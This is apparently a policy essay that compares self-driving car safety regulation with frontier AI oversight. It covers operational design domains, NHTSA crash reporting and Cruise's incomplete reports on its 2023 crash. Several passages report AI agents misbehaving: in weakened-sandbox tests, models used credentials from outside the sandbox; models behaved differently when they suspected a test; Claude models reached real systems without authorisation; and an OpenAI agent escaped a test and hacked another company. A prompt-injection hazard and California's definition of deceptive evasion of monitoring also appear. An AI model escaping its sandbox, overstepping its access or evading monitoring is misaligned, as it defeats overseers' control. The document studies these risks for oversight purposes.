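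Frontier developers have never published disengagement reports, and there is little sign that they borrowed from them. Anthropic's figures on interruptions resemble California's reports, but the works it lists as helpful in framing its study are about AI agents, and none is about those reports. Lin and colleagues do connect California's reports with other kinds of AI, but as a warning about how people misuse such data. Developers may have been right not to copy the report, which the DMV itself dropped two months after Anthropic published its study. But California's companies also had to tell a regulator each year where their systems had needed human help, and nothing frontier developers now publish serves that purpose.

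## Can a general-purpose model have an operational design domain?

A count of takeovers is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions the system was working in. Self-driving car engineers define those conditions in advance as the operational design domain (ODD). Frontier developers would find this harder, because the same model may help with a tax return, a poem and a chemistry problem within an hour.

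### A robotaxi's domain

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which engineers designed it to function. A Level 5 car would be limited only by conditions that would also stop a competent human driver.

A framework that NHTSA published in 2018 sorts the conditions into six categories. An invented robotaxi company might fill them in like this:

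| Category | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Paved streets with lane markings | Dirt tracks, flooded streets |
| Operational constraints | Speeds up to 45 mph | Anything faster |
| Objects | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, emergency vehicles | Livestock on the road |
| Connectivity | A working link to remote staff | Areas with no mobile signal |
| Environmental conditions | Day or night, light rain, visibility of at least 60 metres | Snow, thick fog |
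| Zones | The mapped service area | Construction zones, other cities |

Each limit needs a reason. At 45 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 39 metres to stop. With the 15-metre margin from the earlier pedestrian example, it has to see 54 metres ahead, which the company rounded up to 60. At 35 mph it would need to see only 40 metres ahead, so the company could allow thicker fog if its cars drove more slowly.

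Like a disengagement average, a test score depends on the mix of conditions in which it was measured. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Wiesbrock's solution is to attach probabilities to the conditions in the ODD. He demonstrates this on automatic trains, where tests would include fog about as often as the train will encounter it.

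### When the car leaves its domain

If fog arrives during a trip, the car has to detect that it is leaving its domain and reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't safely continue. A Level 4 car has to do this by itself, ideally by pulling over out of traffic.

Safety engineers have long planned for this kind of stop. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones, such as a crash. But whether a halt is safe depends on where it happens. In San Francisco, stalled robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car that develops a fault on a railway crossing should try to clear the tracks before it stops.

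Regulators can add limits of their own, by place, speed or weather. California's 2026 rules bar driverless heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations. The California DMV wanted to keep the trucks out of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres, where driving is more complex. It dropped a plan to make companies list every route in advance after they objected that the list would be hard to maintain.

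A domain can also shrink without warning. If an emergency official sends a message marking an area to avoid, the company must direct its fleet to leave or stay out.

### Khlaaf's proposal

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked on the Adelard templates for autonomous systems, proposed using ODDs for AI systems in general. Khlaaf complained that most assessments of algorithms looked at a system's general properties and ignored where people would use it. A wrong answer is harmless if it gives a film's release date but could kill someone if it gives a drug dose. Since people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, the number of possible harms is enormous, and Khlaaf considered evaluating its risk "intractable" without a defined operating envelope.

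She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She therefore thought it unproductive to start by evaluating a model for every possible task, and wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf also distinguished safety from alignment. She took value alignment to mean that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. To an engineer, this is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, including harm that a system causes while doing what its makers intended. In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would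 make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cut in front of a cyclist to reach its lane would meet the system requirement but break the safety requirement.

This distinction is a useful reminder that a helpful, well-mannered model is not necessarily safe. It is less clear for models that might pursue aims of their own, because a model that deceives its operators is both misaligned and, by Khlaaf's definition, a hazard. People also usually want a model's values to include not hurting bystanders. Khlaaf replied that even a system with good intentions written into its specification needs a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harms that nobody intended.

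She also warned against borrowing methods designed for hardware. Failure modes and effects analysis, which Clymer and colleagues adapted for frontier models a year later, suits parts that wear out at random and at a known rate. Software fails because of its design, so it will fail whenever the same circumstances recur.

#### Five categories

Khlaaf replaced the roads and weather of a car's ODD with five categories. The first is the application, such as law, finance or human health. The second, users and agents, includes the people who operate the system, the people it makes decisions about, and anyone who labels its data or checks its output. The third, the vector, is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, source code or interface. The last two are protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability, and assets, such as data, computing power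 and money.

Assessors fill in a table row for each hazard, working through the categories. One of Khlaaf's rows is for a skin cancer classifier whose training data represented some groups poorly. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is that the system mistakes a cancer for something benign. The assessors then rate how severe and how likely the harm is. Khlaaf rated this hazard critical and probable, the second-highest step on each scale. The developer reduces the risk and the assessors rate it again, until the assessors consider the system safe enough to deploy.

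The table makes it harder to overlook a group of people or a route to harm. But Khlaaf left the problem of estimating likelihood to future research, and without a way to estimate it, the ratings are informed guesses. Her categories are also more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. An assessor who sees "disability" in the table will think about disabled people, but it isn't a condition that a system can enter or leave, as a car enters fog. And her proposal has no minimal risk condition, so a developer who followed it would still have to decide what the model should do outside its domain.

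### A coding agent's domain

Coding agents are a good test of the idea, because companies already use them for one fairly well-defined kind of work. In this invented example, an online shop uses one to fix bugs in its website, and an assessor applies Khlaaf's categories:

| Category | Entry for this agent | A hazard it brings to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Commerce | A faulty fix charges customers twice |
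| Users and agents | The programmer, a colleague who reviews the code, the customers | The reviewer approves a change too long to read properly |
| Vector | Bug reports, outside software libraries, the command line | Someone hides instructions in a bug report and the agent follows them |
| Protected characteristics | Disability | A redesign removes labels that blind customers' screen readers need |
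| Assets | Customer records, passwords, the computing budget | The agent deletes live records while tidying up after a test |

The shop still has to set limits that address these hazards. It could confine the agent to one code repository, give it a practice database of invented customers, withhold the live site's passwords, and allow it to download only approved libraries. It would also cap the length of each change so the reviewer has time to read it.

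If a task needs something outside these limits, the agent could stop, set its changes aside where they can't affect the website, and ask the programmer what to do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for company software that includes agents, treats a return to an earlier stable state as the equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition.

This works well for code, because programmers routinely save old versions. But an agent can't take back an email or a payment, and stopping halfway through a database update may leave the database in a worse state than finishing would. The shop would have to work out in advance which tasks the agent can safely abandon.

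### Upstream and downstream safety

The shop's assessment starts with how the shop uses the agent, while a frontier developer's safety framework starts with what a model can do, whoever uses it. John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York call the first approach downstream safety and the second upstream safety.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use the example of a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

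Car engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will go. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers had advised on an electric motor assessed this way. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel or a single motor to the rear axle, and covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

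McDermid and colleagues also note that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time in tests, whereas engineers in other industries may aim for no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. They don't conclude that the models are unacceptable, because the same failure rate could be tolerable in one use and disastrous in another, and the frameworks seldom specify the use.

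Unlike Khlaaf, they see a permanent role for assessing a model out of context. They compare a model's ability to help with biological weapons to what aviation engineers call a particular risk, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. The harm can spread well beyond the part that failed, so somebody has to assess the whole system. They would leave the safety of AI in shipping to the maritime regulator and give a national AI regulator the problems that no single industry's regulator can handle, such as a fault that hits the booking systems for trains, planes and buses at the same time.

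McDermid and colleagues also want developers' tests to help the engineers downstream. A developer might find that its model does badly when conditions differ from its training data. Engineers using the model in a French car could then ask whether road signs in Germany look different, or are smaller and so harder to detect from a distance. Nobody yet has a standard way to translate findings about the model into findings about the car, and McDermid and colleagues present this as a research programme.

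### What developers do instead

One way frontier developers limit how people use their models is through a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, such as build weapons, and allows everything else. A robotaxi, by contrast, may not drive in any conditions outside its ODD until engineers have shown that it can handle them.

Permission settings control what an agent may do without asking. They are closer to an operational design domain because they restrict the system itself. But unlike a robotaxi passenger, who can't extend the service area, an agent's user can usually relax these restrictions, as experienced users of Claude Code often do.

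#### One model, two products

Access tiers give different people different versions of a system. Anthropic used them in November 2026, when it released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

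The tiers date from earlier in the year. At first Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, it released a public version (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In August it opened Mythos 5 to companies' security teams, on condition that humans review the results (Mboizi, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*, 2026). The next version of Fable let any user search source code for security weaknesses (Anthropic, *System Card* for the 5.1 models, 2026).

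Self-driving car companies also expand their domains in steps, but in California the DMV must approve each major expansion. Anthropic decided by itself when its safeguards were good enough.

Fable's safeguards include something like a minimal risk condition. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a question touched on certain subjects, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. It has since tried to reduce such mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

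The resemblance to an ODD is limited. An ODD keeps a car away from conditions in which it might fail, whereas Fable's safeguards keep most users away from subjects in which the model might succeed, such as breaking into a power company's computers. A weaker model is therefore a good fallback for Fable, although a weaker driving system would be no help in fog. A hospital also can't use the tiers to judge whether Fable is reliable enough to summarise its patients' notes. Biologists and security researchers have long vetted people before giving them dangerous materials, so Anthropic had no need to take the idea from cars.

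#### Leaving the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Its boundary is as clearly defined as that of a robotaxi's service area. But unlike a robotaxi, which doesn't look for a way out of its service area to finish a trip, an agent may find that the quickest way to complete a task is to use a password it wasn't supposed to have.

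Anthropic tested for this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in a short time, but 3.1% is still high for a boundary that people rely on. An agent that came across 100 such openings, with a 3.1% chance of using each, would have a 96% chance of using at least one. The test doesn't measure how often agents meet such openings in ordinary work, and a well-built sandbox should have very few.

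The true rate could also be higher than the test suggests, because Mythos 5.2 may have realised that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The figure doesn't come from the sandbox test, but if Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, it would leave sandboxes more often in real use.

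A sandbox can also fail because people set it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A narrow product can have something much closer to an ODD, and a government can help set it. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system treats only acne and can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

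Human supervision loosens as the system builds up a record. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. California's permit stages follow a similar pattern, though no document connects the two.

The formula RAND used for test miles can also be applied to the pilot's prescriptions. If physicians find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If they find none among 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Those limits would be alarming for chemotherapy, but they may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm. The pilot has reduced the evidence it needs by keeping to a short list of mild treatments. A developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same, because its evidence also has to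 cover the most dangerous uses.

The pilot fits the division of work that McDermid and colleagues recommend. The state can decide whether a product prescribes acne cream safely without knowing whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

### Levels without domains

AI researchers have borrowed the driving levels more readily than the ODD. Graded scales of automation are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. But several newer scales cite SAE J3016 directly, so the borrowing is documented in those cases.

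One of these scales came from a frontier developer, Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues proposed levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. They hoped the levels would give people a common language, as the driving levels had. They also proposed levels of autonomy and, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, expected the higher ones to become possible as AI grew more capable and more general. The same survey reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE scale for AI agents in 2025.

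*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from ability. Its five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper shows how one agent could work at any of the five levels with the same model and the same request for help with an economics question. This approach is closer to J3016, in which a car's level depends on what its makers designed it to do and indicates little about how well it drives.

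*Data Agents* (2026), which covers agents that prepare and analyse data, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which is about machines that may refuse human instructions, both use scales from 0 to 5. The same number can mean quite different things:

| Scale | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Drives itself within its ODD; a person takes over on request | Drives itself within its ODD; nobody has to take over |
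| *Data Agents* | Runs a wide range of data tasks under human supervision | Needs no supervision or explicit instructions |
| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | Works alone continuously, but a person can override it |
| *The AAM/5C Model* | Takes less critical actions alone and refers anything outside its domain to a person | Also takes highly critical actions, within a bounded domain |

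A Level 3 data agent needs supervision, as a Level 2 car does, so someone who knows the driving levels could easily expect too much of the agent.

The larger loss is the operational design domain (ODD). Under J3016, a shuttle that drives one loop of a university campus at 15 mph and a robotaxi that covers most of a city can both be Level 4, and engineers need the ODD to tell them apart. The level alone is even less informative for a general-purpose agent, since "Level 4" could describe one that sorts holiday photographs or one that manages a pension fund. *The AAM/5C Model* is the only scale in the table besides J3016 that makes a stated domain central to both levels.

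### Why generality gets in the way

A Level 5 car would have to be safe in every condition a driver might meet, but nobody could test it in all of them. A developer that offers a model for use on any task takes on a similar burden of proof, unless it says which uses it hasn't tested.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the domain wide. *Sapien* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing rules on agents, describes products such as Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark that handle a wide range of tasks from plain-language requests. People buy them because they don't have to check a list of approved tasks first.

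Even if a developer wrote a list, a model might not detect that a task fell outside it. A programmer at the online shop could ask the coding agent to help with a friend's drug-dose calculator. Every file would stay in the sandbox and the agent would use only its everyday commands, but the work would have moved from commerce to human health. A car can detect fog more easily, because fog affects what its sensors measure.

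Some dangers don't depend on the approved use. For example, approving a model only for tax returns wouldn't reduce the damage if someone stole its weights.

Khlaaf proposes handling the problem of scale by assessing one use at a time and deploying the model only for uses that pass. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, proposes that researchers place any claim that an agent is general within a hierarchy of domains and tasks, for example household work, then moving objects, then moving them indoors. Developers could organise their assessments the same way. Related tasks also share skills, so an agent that can buy and return goods online should be able to book hotels, which also involves filling in forms and navigating websites. A developer could use these relationships between tasks to extend a model's operational design domain one task at a time, as long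 as it tested each one.

One suggestion for noticing the boundary is to have the model stop when it is unsure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes fields ask for clarification or decline to answer rather than risk a confident mistake. This approach would help with the drug calculator only if the agent recognised that the stakes had changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on the model as little as possible. They doubt that anyone can understand a learned system well enough to rule out dangerous faults, so they surround it with simpler systems that check what it does, ending with conventional software that engineers can verify. For cars, they also propose "micro-ODDs", which are smaller-scale operating domains, to reduce reliance on learned perception. They extend the general approach to language models.

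Guarding a coding agent is easier than guarding a car in one respect. The agent's guard can read the exact command before it runs and block anything that touches the live database, while a car's guard has to perceive the road, which usually takes more machine learning, with its own faults. But the agent's guard can't tell from the command what the work is for, so it wouldn't block work on the drug calculator.

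The company that deploys a model can therefore define a domain better than the company that trains it. The shop knows it wants only bug fixes, and it can choose the tools, the data and the people who check the work. But it can't examine how the model was trained, so it depends on the developer to tell it which mistakes to expect.

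## How did crash reporting for self-driving cars work?

Regulators need to know what happens on the road, as well as what a company's safety case predicts. Since 2021, self-driving car companies in the United States have had to report crashes to NHTSA, and companies testing in California must also report to the state's DMV.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA can legally order companies to file reports. In June 2021 it used that power to issue the Standing General Order to a list of carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. Until then, how soon NHTSA heard about a crash involving automation depended largely on the manufacturer.

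The original order gave companies 24 hours to report a crash that caused serious injury or death, according to FleetOwner. An amendment that August only moved the reports to a new web portal. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a larger revision, which added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and changed the definition of "engaged". Companies still had to report serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day.

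The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025. It sets these deadlines:

| What happened | Automated driving system (ADS) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Five days | Five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report |
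| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle ran into the automated car | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Otherwise it could leave out a crash in which the software handed back control a second before impact. The company must also report crashes in which its car touched nothing, such as when a robotaxi brakes sharply and the two cars behind it collide. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news article, even if it hasn't checked the facts.

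Under the third amendment, companies no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company reports each crash. The law firm Sidley noted in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, but concluded that NHTSA had kept the order's structure and significantly eased the reporting. The order lasts three years from April 2025, and Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

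### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as downloadable files. Each entry lists the company, the vehicle, the type of road, what the car hit and a written account of the crash. NHTSA removes personal information and gives the month of the crash but not the day.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. NHTSA doesn't allow such requests for the rest of the form, because that kind of information is already widely available from police and crash databases. A company has to justify each request, and NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the request.

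These three items are also among the most useful to outsiders. Without them, a researcher may know that a robotaxi hit a parked van but not whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for, or whether the company has since replaced the software.

### California's collision reports

A company testing self-driving cars in California must report a collision to the DMV within ten days, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The DMV's form, OL 316, includes a section for describing what happened. Collision reports are separate from the old disengagement reports.

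Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, read the collision rule as covering only cars on a testing permit. So when one of its commercial robotaxis had the worst crash in the company's history, Cruise sent the DMV an insurance form instead of an OL 316. The insurance form had no space to describe the crash.

### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching about 7.5 mph.

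The Cruise car moved because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected the person underneath. Pulling out of traffic is often a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it added to the danger.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed account of the following weeks, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise and GM had hired the firm, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

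Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the first impact and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's leaders focused on correcting this, and the company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director posted in the company's crisis chat that the car had moved with the woman under it. Even after learning this, Cruise kept giving the media an incomplete account.

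More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash, letting it "speak for itself", and to answer questions.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out before the dragging, and Cruise didn't mention it | That afternoon |
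| California DMV | Cruise says it played the full video, and the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | By 13 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They watched the full video and asked about the second movement, which Cruise confirmed | During the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned, and the two sides disagree about whether it offered to show the video | 19 October |

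San Francisco officials noticed the car's second movement without prompting, so the video was informative when it worked. But the Cruise director who showed it to NHTSA used a home computer with a poor connection. A Cruise lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" in notes for that meeting. Any of the six Cruise employees on the call could have briefly described the dragging when the video failed.

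A bad connection can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports. NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed its one-day report about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, but didn't mention the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the report didn't know about it, but he had sent a draft for approval to lawyers who did. In its ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

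Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm called Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive" and "nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, although it heard second-hand that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

The firm acknowledged that it had not interviewed the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at GM, which was also the firm's client.

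### Suspension, fines and GM's withdrawal

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had hindered its safety assessment by failing to disclose the second movement. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Within days it stopped driverless operations in every city, and it then recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

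Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500. Under the *Consent Order* it signed with NHTSA in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. It had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met their conditions for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise's admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. Companies sometimes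 accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove what individual employees intended, but Quinn Emanuel's conclusion shouldn't be treated as final either.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By GM's account, the crash was not the only reason. The suspension probably harmed Cruise more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million, because it closed the company's driverless service in its home city in a day.

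The DMV could act this quickly because Cruise needed its permit. NHTSA, which had no permit to suspend, opened an investigation two weeks after the crash but took almost a year to penalise the company for its reports. But NHTSA had better evidence of incomplete disclosure, because it had a written report that omitted something the form asked for. The DMV had no OL 316, so it had to argue with Cruise about what had appeared on a video call, and even a forensic search of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the dispute. A regulator in the DMV's position needs both the power to stop the cars and a written account for which it can hold the company responsible.

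Under the 2025 order, Cruise would have had five days to file its first report. The extra time might have helped the paralegal find out about the dragging, but Cruise was still leaving it out a week later, so the shorter deadline was not the main problem.

### What the crash data can't show

Even when companies report honestly, their reports are a poor basis for statistics. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, that one crash can produce several reports, because companies send updates and two companies with different information may both report it. NHTSA links these reports with an identification number, but this can fail if a company enters the vehicle's details incorrectly. Some reports are also wrong or incomplete, because companies must file them before verifying what happened.

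Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. A robotaxi records a crash with many sensors and can alert its operator immediately. Most cars with Level 2 driver assistance belong to private owners, and some send little or no data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A carmaker that installs better recording equipment can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer.

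Crash report counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable. Many small bumps that companies once had to report now fall below the $1,000 threshold, so a drop in reports that summer wouldn't necessarily mean the cars had improved.

The most serious gap is that the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. Lin and colleagues call this kind of problem an exposure mismatch. NHTSA can require mileage data. Its consent order with Cruise made the company report the miles its vehicles drove in each zip code, along with software updates and known traffic violations.

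### Press reports and mandatory records

Where no law requires reports, researchers often rely on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, is built largely from news stories. Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test how well such a collection tracks actual incidents, because they could compare it with California's mandatory collision reports.

The database listed 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, covered by 565 press reports. The average reporting delay was 170 days. A few late articles about old crashes can raise an average like this, but a regulator relying on press reports could still wait months.

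The press records also missed most of the collisions. From January 2019, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 collision reports. In more than half of the months it had none, although companies reported at least one collision to the DMV every month.

The number of press reports hardly rose and fell with the number of collisions, which suggests that the press did not cover a steady share of them. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for press reports to arrive two months late raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

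The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", modelled on the phases of an epidemic. The press records and the DMV's data indicated the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so the press records were a poor guide to the phase in the DMV's data.

The press records were more useful for finding turning points, because journalists are much more likely to cover a company's arrival or collapse than another minor crash. The researchers could identify Waymo's early testing, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's crash in October 2023 by reading the stories.

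#### From a count to a rate

Abraham and colleagues used California's test mileage to estimate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while the number per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month, or roughly 1.1 over the four years. If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The data is therefore consistent with safer driving but doesn't establish it.

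The mileage is also incomplete, because the DMV's annual figures left out commercial service. Cruise's car was in commercial service when it dragged the woman, so the press records include the crash, but the calculation probably left out the miles driven by cars like it. As commercial service grew, this would have made the rate look worse than it was.

Even an imperfect count of miles is much better than the data the researchers had for their other case, deepfakes. Nobody reports how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They treated the result as a measure of reporting relative to the availability of the tools, not as a rate of harm.

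### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies could publish more than the law requires, but they seldom do. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. They wanted to know why companies still rarely shared this data when tools for sharing it existed.

The main obstacle to sharing data was that companies had little incentive to do it. Engineers put a lot of work into finding the important moments in their recordings and preparing them for training, and the resulting data can reveal how a company's models and software work. Interviewees said sharing was politically difficult even between teams in the same company, and they saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. Twelve people can't represent a whole industry, but their view fits the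 companies' behaviour and makes some commercial sense. If a company spent millions of dollars learning how to avoid a rare kind of crash, sharing that knowledge would give its rivals the benefit for free.

Official crash forms don't give an engineer at another company enough detail to recreate a crash in simulation. Sandhaus and colleagues found that even the most comprehensive public datasets lack necessary details such as the car's speed at impact, its exact location and how everyone involved was moving.

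The researchers propose separating what the public needs to know from what a company can reasonably keep private. Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the models that handle them, and universities could act as intermediaries. They also suggest that policymakers write data-sharing rules that take competition into account.

Cruise's crash would work well as a test in a shared simulator. Any robotaxi company could test, without Cruise's software, what its own car does when a person lands in its path from the next lane and ends up underneath. But it would need to know that Cruise's car moved again after stopping. Cruise left that out of its first two crash reports, and NHTSA published it five weeks after the crash, in Cruise's recall notice.

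## What must frontier developers report when something goes wrong?

When Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports, NHTSA could penalise the company because the Standing General Order required those details. Frontier developers had no comparable duty under state law until January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The state laws cover far fewer events than NHTSA's order. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, and California said that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

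### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
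- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

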